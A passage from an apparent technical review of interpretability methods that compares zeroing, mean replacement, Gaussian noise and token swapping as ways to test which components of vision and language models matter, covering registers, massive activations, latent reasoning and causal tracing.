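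Redundancy is another possible explanation. The [CLS] token also contains class information, so a model might use the registers' information when it is available and manage without it otherwise. The experiment shows that the tasks don't require image-specific registers, but it doesn't show that the model never uses them.

The result also applies only to frozen models and the tasks in the study. Parodi and colleagues leave open whether register content matters for fine-tuning, few-shot adaptation or image generation. In DINOv3, zeroing the registers improved classification from the [CLS] vector at some middle layers and strongly harmed it only at the final ones.

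Parodi and colleagues still think the registers have an important structural role, based partly on zeroing the [CLS] token. This lowered the segmentation score of DINOv2 without registers from 70.8 to 33.7 percent, but lowered the scores of the models with registers by less than 1 point. They conclude that registers remove the patches' dependence on [CLS]. They may be right, but the objection to zeroing registers applies here too, because the model without registers may need only a typical [CLS] vector and not the one for the given image.

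### Large constants in language models

Language models have a more extreme case of this problem. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few numbers in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. There are usually fewer than ten, and they stay roughly constant through most of the middle layers, according to the summary in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

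Zeroing these few numbers where they first appear destroys a model's ability to predict text. The 2024 paper measures this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each correct token. A perplexity of 5,000 is equivalent to choosing among 5,000 equally likely tokens. After zeroing, one model's perplexity was infinite on three collections of text, and another's was between 4,759 and 5,729.

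Replacing the same massive activations with their means over many texts barely changes performance. Neither zero nor the mean contains information about the current text, so lost information can't explain why zeroing does so much damage. These activations act as fixed offsets that the rest of the model relies on.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter form of the mean test. It computes the means from 100 samples of one text collection, then tests how well the model predicts text from three others. The means therefore can't help the model by reflecting something specific to the test texts.

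### The distance between the mean and zero

Registers and massive activations suggest a rule: zeroing should do more damage than mean replacement when a component's usual mean lies far from zero. Part of this rule follows from the definitions. Let g(a) be the average damage from replacing a component with the constant a, as in the derivation of optimal ablation. Zeroing causes damage g(0) and mean replacement causes g(μ). Suppose that moving the constant by a distance d, anywhere between 0 and μ, changes the damage by at most K · d. Then

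|g(0) − g(μ)| ≤ K · ‖μ‖.

If μ is close to zero, the two replacements must give nearly the same result, unless later layers are so sensitive that K is very large. If μ is far from zero, the results may differ greatly or hardly at all, because the inequality only sets a maximum for the gap.

The component's variation matters too. Write V for the sum of the variances of its coordinates. The average squared distance between the original activation and its replacement is V for the mean and ‖μ‖² + V for zero. Zeroing therefore moves the activation further by a factor of

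1 + ‖μ‖² / V.

In the component that Networks A and B share, ‖μ‖² is 100 and V is 1, so zeroing moves the activation 101 times as far in squared distance as mean replacement does. In Network A, zeroing lowers accuracy by 50 points and mean replacement doesn't lower it. In Network B, both reduce accuracy to chance, even though μ and V are the same. Once mean replacement has reduced performance to chance, zeroing can't make it worse. The same effect occurs with the [CLS] token in a real model.

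A large mean may also have no effect on the answer. If a component near the output adds 5 to every token's logit, its mean is far from zero, but zeroing that contribution changes nothing because softmax gives the same probabilities when all logits shift by the same amount.

### Comparisons in language models

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compares zeroing with mean replacement in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, the researchers selected the 1 percent of residual-stream units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They overwrote those units and measured how much less often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

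The correlations follow the pattern that the rule predicts. The five models with the high correlations mentioned earlier (0.988 to 0.999) were Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations were around 0.0001 or less. Gemma came next at 0.766, and GPT-2, which has larger means, had the lowest correlation at 0.541.

However, this result is less informative than it looks, because the paper defines the mean over the activations of all units in all layers, which would be a single number for the whole model. Positive and negative activations cancel out in such an average, so it can be close to zero even if many units have means far from zero. If the mean were 0.0001, for example, replacing activations with it would be practically the same as zeroing them, and a high correlation between the two interventions would be almost guaranteed. The study would then confirm that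 nearly identical replacements have nearly identical effects, but it couldn't show that zero is a normal value for the units in question.

The control with random units supports the same conclusion. Overwriting a random 1 percent of units lowered accuracy by an average of 1.68 points with zeros and 5.82 points with the mean. The choice should have made almost no difference in the five models where the mean was practically zero, so the increase must come mainly from GPT-2 and Gemma, where the supposedly safer replacement did more harm than zeroing. A shared average can be a poor substitute for an individual unit's normal value, especially if a few very large activations dominate it. As a result, overwriting the selected units with the mean lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points more than overwriting random ones, compared with 5.9 points more with zeros.

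The choice of average also matters for weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages a model's weights rather than its activations, and compares zeros with three kinds of mean. The mean of a whole weight matrix is very close to zero, and using it gave a KL divergence that typically differed from that of zeroing by about 2 percent. Row and column means are further from zero, and the typical differences were about 17 percent for rows and 55 percent for columns.

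In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a small comparison using attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. To find which of the model's 1,024 heads mattered most for mathematics, they zeroed random subsets and estimated each head's contribution by regression. They then removed the top five heads together and tested the model on simple arithmetic and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

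| Replacement for the five heads | Change on GSM8K, points | Change on arithmetic, points | Change on general benchmarks, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The ranges are standard deviations over four random seeds. Zeroing did slightly more damage on both mathematical tests, but the differences of 4.3 and 4.8 points are within the spread between seeds. The search also tended to make zeroing look more damaging, because a head was more likely to reach the top five if zeroing it happened to do unusually large damage.

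Most of the loss on GSM8K therefore doesn't come from removing the heads' constant output. Zeroing five random heads lowers the score by only 6.0 points on average, so general fragility doesn't explain the loss either. Unlike with the registers, zeroing and mean replacement support the same conclusion here. But mean replacement can also cause some spoofing, so deletion may not account for the full 36.3-point loss.

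The comparison covers only these mathematical heads. Bair and colleagues also identified "universal heads" in the first two layers, and found that zeroing them harmed performance on almost every task. With one of them zeroed, the model repeated a single sentence on GSM8K and printed rows of backticks on a programming test. Bair and colleagues suggest that such heads perform basic functions that all coherent text requires. But losing a large constant would probably also make a model's output nonsensical. Replacing these heads' outputs with their means would help distinguish the two explanations.

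### Where the zero goes

The effect of zeroing also depends on where in the computation the experimenter writes the zeros. In GPT-2 small, each attention head produces 64 numbers at each position. The attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a vector of 768 numbers, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed 64 numbers after the mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

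Huang compared the faulty method with zeroing each head before the mixing, on a task where the model had to repeat a sequence of four words. The two methods' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common.

With the zeros in the right place, zeroing the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 on prompts that Huang had not used to select them, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads. This control shows that the selected heads matter more than others under zeroing, but it can't show why. A head with an unusually large mean would also stand out from random heads, just as the registers stood out from random patches.

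Huang acknowledges that zeros are off-distribution and that the study lacks a mean-ablation check. That check would be particularly useful here because the effect of zeroing the heads was not clearly specific to copying. Zeroing them also harmed an unrelated arithmetic task, and the difference between the tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.078 in the main run and 0.274 in a larger one). General disruption from the zeros could explain this result, but so could heads that serve both tasks.

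*Thinking Sparks!* defends zeroing by comparing it to pruning, where engineers delete parts of a network to make it smaller. But even in pruning, engineers can delete a head and add its mean output to a constant in the same layer. The smaller network then behaves as it would under mean replacement, with almost no extra computation.

### When zero is the normal value

In an early experiment, described in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks that classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. These networks produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers indicating where in the image a certain pattern occurs. The researchers overwrote more and more feature maps and recorded how accuracy declined. Zeroing did significantly less damage than replacing each element of a map with its mean. The rule suggests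 that the mean should be at least as safe as zero, because no constant is closer to the original activations in average squared distance.

Morcos and colleagues report this result without explaining it, but a likely reason is that their networks used ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A unit after a ReLU outputs exactly zero whenever its pattern is absent, so later layers often receive zeros during training.

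Replacing a unit's output with its mean can cause more errors than zeroing it if the output is usually zero but occasionally large. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on the 10 percent of images that contain its pattern and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never produces. If a later unit detects the pattern whenever this output is above 0.5, zeroing causes errors on the 10 percent of images that contain the pattern, because the later unit misses it. Using the mean causes errors on the other 90 percent, because the later unit detects a pattern that isn't there. This happens even though the mean is slightly closer to the original activations, with an average squared distance of 9 compared with 10 for zero.

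Training with dropout can also make zeros harmless, but only up to a point. Morcos and colleagues trained other networks with dropout rates of 10, 20 or 30 percent. These networks lost very little training accuracy when the researchers zeroed no more than that fraction of their units. Beyond it, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated quickly, while those trained on real labels held up much better. Training with a moderate number of zeros therefore does not protect every network against a larger number. This matters for keep-only tests, which overwrite most components at once.

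The opposite problem arises when a component's mean output is zero but zero is not a normal value. Suppose a component outputs +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the network computes its score as u · |h|/10, where h is the component's output and u is the right answer from another path. The score depends on the magnitude of h but not its sign. Because the mean of h is 0, zeroing and mean replacement are the same intervention, and both reduce accuracy to chance. Random replacement always inserts +10 or −10, so accuracy stays at 100 percent. Similar results from zeroing and mean replacement therefore don't establish that a model needs a component's information, because both can remove a property the activation normally has, such as its large magnitude in this example.

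## How does the amount of noise change the answer?

An experiment with a single noise level can't show how the harm changes with the amount of noise. In the invented Network A from earlier, additive noise with a standard deviation of 1 did almost no harm, but an experimenter who tried only a standard deviation of 10 might have concluded that the network needed the component's information.

### How far noise moves an activation

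Take an activation of length L with d coordinates, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each coordinate. The average squared length of the noise is d · s². In a space with hundreds of dimensions, its actual length is almost always close to s√d, so its size relative to the activation is

r = s√d / L.

The noise is also nearly perpendicular to the activation. Its component along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of s, which in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small is only about 4 percent of the noise's total length. By Pythagoras' theorem, the noisy vector therefore has a length of about L√(1 + r²), and its expected cosine similarity to the original is about

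L / (L√(1 + r²)) = 1/√(1 + r²).

| Relative size r | Cosine similarity | Angle from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 6° |
| 1 | 0.707 | 45° |
| 3 | 0.316 | 72° |
| 10 | 0.100 | 84° |

The ratio r of the noise's typical length to the activation's length depends on the activation's length and number of dimensions, as well as the noise's standard deviation s. For an activation of length 10, s = 0.1 gives r = 0.28 in 768 dimensions and r = 0.64 in 4,096.

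A later layer can still recover information from a noisy activation whose cosine similarity to the original is low. Suppose the layer must distinguish two equally likely activations separated by a distance D. It can ignore all the noise except the part along the line between them, which has a standard deviation of s. The best readout is then right with probability Φ(D/(2s)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With r = 3 in 768 dimensions, s is 0.108 L. If the two activations differ by half of L, the best readout is right 99 percent of the time, even though the noisy vector's cosine similarity to the original is only 0.316. If they differ by a tenth of L, it is right 68 percent of the time. These figures are upper limits, because a trained network may not use the best readout.

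### Choosing the scale

Researchers set the noise scale in several ways. In the table, V is the sum of the variances of the activation's coordinates, as before, and k is a multiplier the experimenter chooses.

| Scale of the noise | Relative size r | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| k times the standard deviation σ of the token embeddings | kσ√d / L | Short vectors receive a larger relative dose |
| k times the vector's own root mean square | k | Every vector receives the same relative dose |
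| k times each coordinate's standard deviation | k√V / L | The dose is small if the mean is large |
| k² times the full covariance matrix | k√V / L | The noise lies in the directions in which activations vary |

Causal tracing usually adds noise with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. If the embeddings average close to zero, this gives r ≈ 3 for an embedding of typical length.

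*Rectified Looped Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method. The root mean square of a vector is L/√d, so the paper's multiplier equals r. This makes amounts of noise comparable between layers and models whose activations differ in length.

However, r can be misleading when most of an activation's length is constant. The component that Networks A and B share outputs (10, s), where this s is +1 or −1. Noise scaled to each coordinate's standard deviation leaves the 10 unchanged and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the second number. r is then only 0.1, but the noise is as large as the signal, so Network B's accuracy falls to 84 percent. To test content dependence, it is therefore more useful to compare the noise with the activation's normal variation than with its length.

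Scaling noise separately for each coordinate also ignores correlations between coordinates. Suppose an activation with 768 coordinates varies equally in 10 directions, each spread evenly over all the coordinates. If the experimenter draws each coordinate's noise separately, only 10/768 of the noise's squared length, or 1.3 percent, falls in those 10 directions. Noise with the full covariance has the same total length but lies entirely within them, so it is about 9 times (√76.8) as strong in the directions that carry the information.

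Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the choice of random noise can reverse a conclusion. They studied sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In earlier work, the approximation errors seemed to change the output abnormally much compared with random perturbations spread evenly over all directions. Lee and Heimersheim instead perturbed activations along the difference between two random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. Against this baseline, the errors no longer looked abnormal. They had stood out in the earlier comparison because the model is less sensitive to evenly spread noise than to noise with realistic correlations.

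### Adding, mixing and replacing

Interpolation towards noise falls between additive noise and noise replacement. It replaces the activation a with (1 − λ)a + λn, where n is a noise vector and λ is between 0 and 1.

Additive noise keeps the original activation a at full strength, however large the noise n becomes. Interpolation weakens the original as it adds noise, so the relative size of the noise, r, is λ/(1 − λ) times ‖n‖/‖a‖. If the two vectors are equally long, r is 0.25 at λ = 0.2, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 4 at λ = 0.8. Interpolation also shortens the vector, by 29 percent at λ = 0.5, because the two parts are nearly perpendicular. At λ = 1 it becomes noise replacement, but at every lower value some information about the input remains. Making replacement noise stronger removes no more information and only makes the replacement less typical.

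*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) instead rotates the activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, so any change in the output must come from the change in direction.

In most transformers, layer normalisation makes large additive noise behave much like replacement. Noise of length rL increases the stream's length from L to about L√(1 + r²), and layer normalisation then divides by this new length. The original activation's contribution to the normalised vector therefore shrinks from 1 to 1/√(1 + r²). At r = 10, the original activation contributes 0.1 and the noise contributes 0.995, so the next block receives an almost random vector of ordinary length.

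Normalisation shrinks signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't remove the remaining information. In 768 dimensions, when the noise vector is 10 times as long as the original activation (r = 10), the original's length is still 2.8 times the noise's standard deviation along the original's direction. But a layer trained on clean activations is unlikely to amplify such a faint signal.

Normalisation acts on the whole residual stream, so the effect of noise here depends on its size relative to the stream, not to the component's own output. If an attention head's output has length 1 in a stream of length 10, noise of length 3 is three times as long as the head's output but only 0.3 times as long as the stream, and it turns the stream by about 17 degrees.

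Where noise is added can also change how much of it reaches later computation. Li and colleagues compared two looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. The standard version passes each loop's output straight to the next loop. Theirs mixes the output with the loop's own input, and the output's weight rises from 1/8 in the first of eight loops to 1 in the last. They added noise with r = 0.5 to the output of every loop, before any mixing, and averaged the results over three sets of noise draws. Loss on a collection of varied text rose by 2.86 nats per token in the standard version and by 0.61 in theirs. Part of this advantage comes from the mixing, which passes on only an eighth of the noise from the first loop, and the advantage was smaller when they added the noise after the mixing.

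Li and colleagues also added noise to the initial input and measured how far the final activation moved. It moved less in their version than in the standard one, but they measured distance before normalisation. Between the first loop and the last, activations grew on average to about five times their length in the standard version and shrank by about a third in theirs. The same change in angle would therefore have produced a larger distance in the standard version. The loss is a fairer comparison because it measures the final predictions.

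### Noise in latent reasoning

Several researchers have measured dose-response curves for latent tokens, the continuous vectors that some models feed back as input in place of written reasoning steps. The Coconut method (Hao et al., 2024) trains a model to reason this way by gradually replacing written steps with latent tokens.

In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model with Coconut to solve GSM8K problems using six latent tokens. They interpolated the latent tokens towards Gaussian noise and generated five answers to each problem, using dropout to vary the answers. Pass@5 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of the five answers is right. The last column shows the average number of right answers divided by five.

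| Share of noise, λ | r, if noise and latent tokens are equally long | Pass@5 | Individual answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.20% | 31.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 38.67% | 30.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 34.80% | 24.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 20.32% | 11.0% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 15.62% | 7.4% |
| 1 | noise only | 12.59% | 6.4% |

Pass@5 falls to about half its original value at λ = 0.6, and more than half of the total drop occurs between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. A test at λ = 0.2 alone would suggest that the latent tokens hardly matter.

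The paper doesn't give the scale of the noise, so the second column depends on an assumption. Wang, Vu and colleagues also measured how widely the latent tokens in one chain spread around their average, which allows a rough check. This spread was about 19.8, so a typical token must be at least that long. Standard Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions has a length of 27.7, at most 1.4 times that of a typical token. If they used such noise, r was at most 0.35 at λ = 0.2 and at most 2.1 at λ = 0.6. The steep fall would then come roughly where the noise becomes longer than the remaining signal.

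Wang, Vu and colleagues suggest that the model tolerates a little noise because the latent tokens vary in only a few directions, so most of the noise falls in irrelevant ones. The latent tokens scored about 0.013 on a scale from 0, where variation is as concentrated as possible, to 1, where it is equal in all directions. The explanation is plausible, and adding noise with the full covariance of the latent tokens would test it directly. If it is right, this noise should do damage in smaller amounts.

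Answers also changed more than accuracy did. At λ = 0.2, the most common of the five answers changed for 24 percent of the problems. Dropout could have caused some of these changes even without noise, but the experiment doesn't include a second clean run that would show how many.

Even at full noise, the model solved some problems, which Wang, Vu and colleagues take as a reason to question how much the latent tokens contribute. But the noise may also have lowered accuracy by more than the loss of the tokens' information would. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) cites an accuracy of 16.5 percent for a model trained to answer GSM8K problems without any reasoning steps, much higher than Coconut's 6.4 percent at full noise. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't prove that the noise caused spoofing, but the drop from 31.0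 to 6.4 percent may overstate the value of the information in the latent tokens.

### A flat curve at high noise

In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a very different curve for NF-CoT, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that samples 64 latent tokens before it writes a program. They added Gaussian noise to these tokens and measured pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems the model solves when it writes one program per problem.

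| Measure | No noise | Noise with standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the original latent tokens | 1.000 | 0.116 |
| Pass@1 | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Same result (pass or fail) as the original program | 100% | 88.8% |
| Exactly the same text as the original program | 97.3% | 27.8% |

A cosine of 0.116 corresponds to r ≈ 8.6, so the noise was much longer than the latent tokens. Yet pass@1 fell by only 2.4 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped. If 11.2 percent of the results changed and the net loss was 2.4 points, the noise broke about 6.8 percent of the programs and repaired about 4.4 percent.

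Noise changed the text of the programs far more often than their correctness. Tu and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens determine which solution the model writes, but not whether it solves the problem. The sharp drop in exact matches does show that the latent tokens affect the output. However, HumanEval is a poor test of whether they help the model find correct solutions. The same base model, fine-tuned on the same data without latent tokens, solved 84.6 percent of the problems, compared with 85.8 percent for NF-CoT in the main evaluation. Accuracy might therefore hardly have fallen even if noise had removed the whole benefit of the latent tokens.

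MBPP, another set of Python problems, would have been a stronger test, because NF-CoT scored 83.9 percent on it, against 63.3 percent for the fine-tuned model without latent tokens. The noise curve also has no endpoint where random vectors completely replace the latent tokens, so it is unclear how much of the curve's flatness comes from information that survived the noise.

The effect of noise can reverse as the amount increases. In the same experiment, moderate noise raised the probability that NF-CoT gave to the benchmark's reference solution, while large noise lowered it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the original latent tokens commit the model to one valid program, which may differ from the reference, and that moderate noise weakens this commitment. Testing only moderate noise would have made it look helpful by this measure.

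### Written and latent reasoning under noise

Zou and colleagues compared a GPT-2 model that writes out its reasoning with a Coconut model that uses six latent steps. On GSM8K, the written version's accuracy stayed flat at low noise and then fell sharply, while the latent version's declined steadily from the lowest noise level. On ProsQA, a set of logic problems that require exploring several paths, the latent version was much more stable.

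Their explanation is that writing a word removes small errors. The model chooses the highest-scoring token, and if noise doesn't change that choice, the next step starts from exactly the same text as before. Latent reasoning has no such reset, so errors can accumulate. If each step multiplies an existing error by at most G and adds new noise of average squared length d · s², the average squared error after M steps is at most

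d · s² · (1 + G² + G⁴ + ... + G^(2M − 2)).

With six steps and G = 1, the error can be up to √6 (about 2.4) times as long as the noise from one step. With G = 1.5 it can be up to about 10 times as long, and with G = 0.5 only about 1.15 times. Zou and colleagues state the formula as an equality, but their proof establishes only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that errors must grow this much in a real model.

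Their theorem about written reasoning has a similar weakness. It covers only noise too small to change the chosen token, so the conclusion that the written chain stays unchanged follows from the definition. How much noise a real model can tolerate still has to be measured.

The experiment doesn't compare the written and latent versions fairly because they received noise in different places. In the written version, Zou and colleagues added noise just before the final matrix multiplication that produces the token scores. In the latent version, they added it to every latent token, and the noise then passed through the whole network at the next step. The two curves therefore show the effects of different interventions, even at the same standard deviation.

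The steady decline also seems to conflict with the flat start that Wang, Vu and colleagues found in the same kind of model on the same benchmark. The two studies scale and apply the noise differently, so their noise levels don't match. Wang, Vu and colleagues also tested only six levels, and accuracy had already fallen slightly at λ = 0.2. With more closely spaced levels, the flat start could turn out to be a gentle decline.

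### Why some curves start flat

One reason accuracy can stay flat at low noise is that it depends on a threshold. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 1, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to that margin. The answer stays right with probability Φ(1/s), which is more than 99.9 percent at s = 0.25, 97.7 percent at s = 0.5, 84.1 percent at s = 1 and 69.1 percent at s = 2. Accuracy on each question therefore stays flat at first and then falls. If the margins vary widely between questions, the falls occur at different noise levels, and average accuracy can decline steadily from the start.

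Flat stretches can also come from the network itself. In their *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel proposed that real activations lie on activation plateaus, where small disturbances barely affect the output. They also predicted "sensitive directions", along which a disturbance has an unusually large effect because it resembles a feature that the model uses. They tested this in GPT-2 small by disturbing the residual stream at the last token, early in the network, and measuring the change in a late layer or in the output probabilities. These measurements can detect changes that leave an accuracy score flat.

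*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar pattern between real activations. The experimenters took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved gradually from one to the other. The final activation changed little within some regions and rapidly at the boundaries between them. These regions were absent in untrained models and became sharper with more training and in larger models. This suggests that the network learns them, and that they are not just a consequence of its architecture.

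Later layers may cause these plateaus by correcting small errors. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* notes that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that after a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream, the stream's cosine similarity to its undisturbed version returns towards 1 over the following layers. The size of the disturbance along the added direction also decayed. Growth of the stream can't explain this decay, although it could raise the cosine similarity without any correction by making the disturbance relatively smaller. The added vectors were steering vectors, which researchers choose to influence a model's behaviour, so random noise may not decay in the same way.

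A plateau could explain why Coconut tolerates noise at λ = 0.2, which turns the latent tokens by about 14 degrees if the noise vectors are as long as the token vectors. It is less likely to explain the result for NF-CoT, whose accuracy hardly changed after a turn of about 83 degrees. That result is more likely due to the information that survives the noise and the model's ability to solve HumanEval without latent tokens.

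Plateaus may also be specific to real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared real activations with artificial ones assembled from the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder. The experimenters moved each starting activation towards a random activation and measured how far it could go before a late layer changed by a fixed amount, repeating this 1,000 times. Even artificial activations that imitated the statistical structure of real ones lacked the plateaus found around real ones. If the same is true of Gaussian vectors, even two draws of replacement noise that are close together may produce quite different outputs. Noise experiments therefore need several draws at each noise level, as well as several noise levels.

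## Does noise point to the same components as a swapped-in real value?

Swapping a key word for another real word, instead of adding noise, can make different parts of the network appear to matter. Choosing a sensible amount of noise therefore doesn't settle whether noise is the right corruption. The comparison begins with causal tracing, which made noise a standard corruption.

### Causal tracing

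Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The experimenter first records the activations from a clean run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The experimenter then runs the prompt again, adding the usual noise, at three times the embeddings' standard deviation, to the subject tokens, "The Space Needle". For each layer and token position, the experimenter repeats the noisy run with only that clean activation restored and measures how much more likely "Seattle" becomes.

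The experimenter adds noise only to the input embeddings, although the test concerns activations inside the network. The layers compute the corrupted activations from those noisy embeddings, so the experimenter doesn't choose their values directly.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, with ten noise draws for each, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.47 percent. Restoring a single MLP output barely helped, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Restoring the layers around layer 17 at the last token of the subject raised the probability to 15.0 percent, which recovered about 35 percent of the loss. For attention, restoring the layers around layer 32 at the last token of the prompt had the largest effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention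 later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also checked whether this result depended on how they corrupted the input. They extended the noise to the token after the subject, drew it from a uniform distribution, and drew it from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real embeddings. The traces looked similar each time, although the effects were smaller. But all of these variants used noise, so the checks couldn't show whether replacing the subject with a real word would give the same result.

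### Swapping the subject

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared noise with symmetric token replacement. This second method swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, for example replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The result is still an ordinary prompt, so the model could produce every activation in the corrupted run in normal use.

One factual-recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts, with each prompt serving once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one. It restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 when the corruption was noise, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but hardly peaked when it was a swap to the other prompt. Across different numbers of layers restored together, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with the swap.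 GPT-2 large also had a more pronounced peak with noise.

Part of the peak comes from restoring several layers together. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, they found a weak peak or none under either corruption. Under noise, the peak effect of restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together was 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, respectively. They suggest that the restored layers may together block corrupted information from passing through, or may perform a step that no single layer can.

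The swap made the last subject token stand out more than noise did, even though it flattened the peak across layers. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. This ratio was 4.33 under the swap and 1.74 under noise when they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, and 1.22 and 0.77 when they used logit difference. So under noise, whether the last subject token looks more or less important than the middle ones depends on the metric.

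### Different questions and different starting points

The peak may be lower under the swap because a swap reveals only components that handle the difference between the two prompts, rather than because noise exaggerates the effect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't reveal components that recognise a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, because these do the same work in both prompts. Noise disrupts that shared information too, so restoring it can raise the probability of the right answer.

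The two corrupted runs also start with different logit differences. On Zhang and Nanda's pairs, GPT-2 XL had a mean logit difference of 6.85 in favour of the right answer. Each prompt served as both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so the swapped runs must have averaged −6.85, a gap of 13.7 from the clean runs. Suppose that noise reduces the logit difference to 0, a gap of 6.85. If some MLP layers add 2 to the logit difference in either run, they recover 29 percent of the gap under noise but only 15 percent under the swap.

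Measuring probability instead doesn't avoid this problem. If only two answers compete, adding 2 to a logit difference of 0 raises the right answer's probability from 50 to 88 percent, but adding 2 to a difference of −6.85 raises it only from 0.1 to 0.8 percent. The same contribution can therefore produce a much higher peak under noise on either metric.

Different starting points can't explain every result. Zhang and Nanda also tested arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by corrupting the two numbers in each problem. For addition and subtraction, the swap's results were up to 4 times as concentrated as those from noise. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. Zhang and Nanda say that noise doesn't always give sharper peaks, and that they don't claim its results are illusory or overly inflated.

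Swapping in a real value can also mislead. The swapped run strongly favours the wrong answer, so indiscriminate damage to the model tends to lower that answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this raises the logit difference and looks like recovery. Checking the two answers' scores separately would expose this false recovery.

### Which attention heads appear

On the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name in two ways. They either replaced it with the other name, which reverses the right answer, or added noise to its embedding. They then restored one attention head of GPT-2 small at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

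| Metric | Detected under both | Only under the swap | Only under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | none | 3.0 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 |

Noise and swapped-in real values gave different lists of heads under every metric, and Zhang and Nanda treat this as their main result on the question. But under logit difference, the metric they recommend, the lists differ by only one head. All the detected heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found.

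At least one disagreement comes from the metric rather than from disruption inside the model. Head 11.10 normally lowers the right name's score. The swap already reduces the right name's probability to 0.03, so restoring the head can lower it by at most 0.03. The measured change was −0.022, which fell short of the −0.027 detection threshold. Under noise, the starting probability was 0.13, so restoring the head could lower it further.

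The choice of token to corrupt can matter more than the choice between noise and a swap. Every test in the table missed at least two of the three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the two opening names instead of the repeated one, both noise and swapping detected all three heads under logit difference and under KL divergence. Corrupting the opening names shows where the model handles the names, while corrupting the repeated name shows where it works out which name is the answer.

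Two other tasks gave less clear results. In the Greater-Than task, Zhang and Nanda changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01 or added noise to them. Under logit difference, the swap picked out five helpful heads, four of which also appear in earlier analyses of this circuit. Noise picked out three of the same five, two other helpful heads and three harmful ones. The lists overlap more than Zhang and Nanda suggest when they describe the two sets as mostly disjoint. In a small model that completes Python documentation, noise again produced a longer list under logit difference, but two heads appeared under both corruptions and all three metrics. Noise may therefore identify the strongest components and still add many doubtful ones.

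### Does noise break the mechanism?

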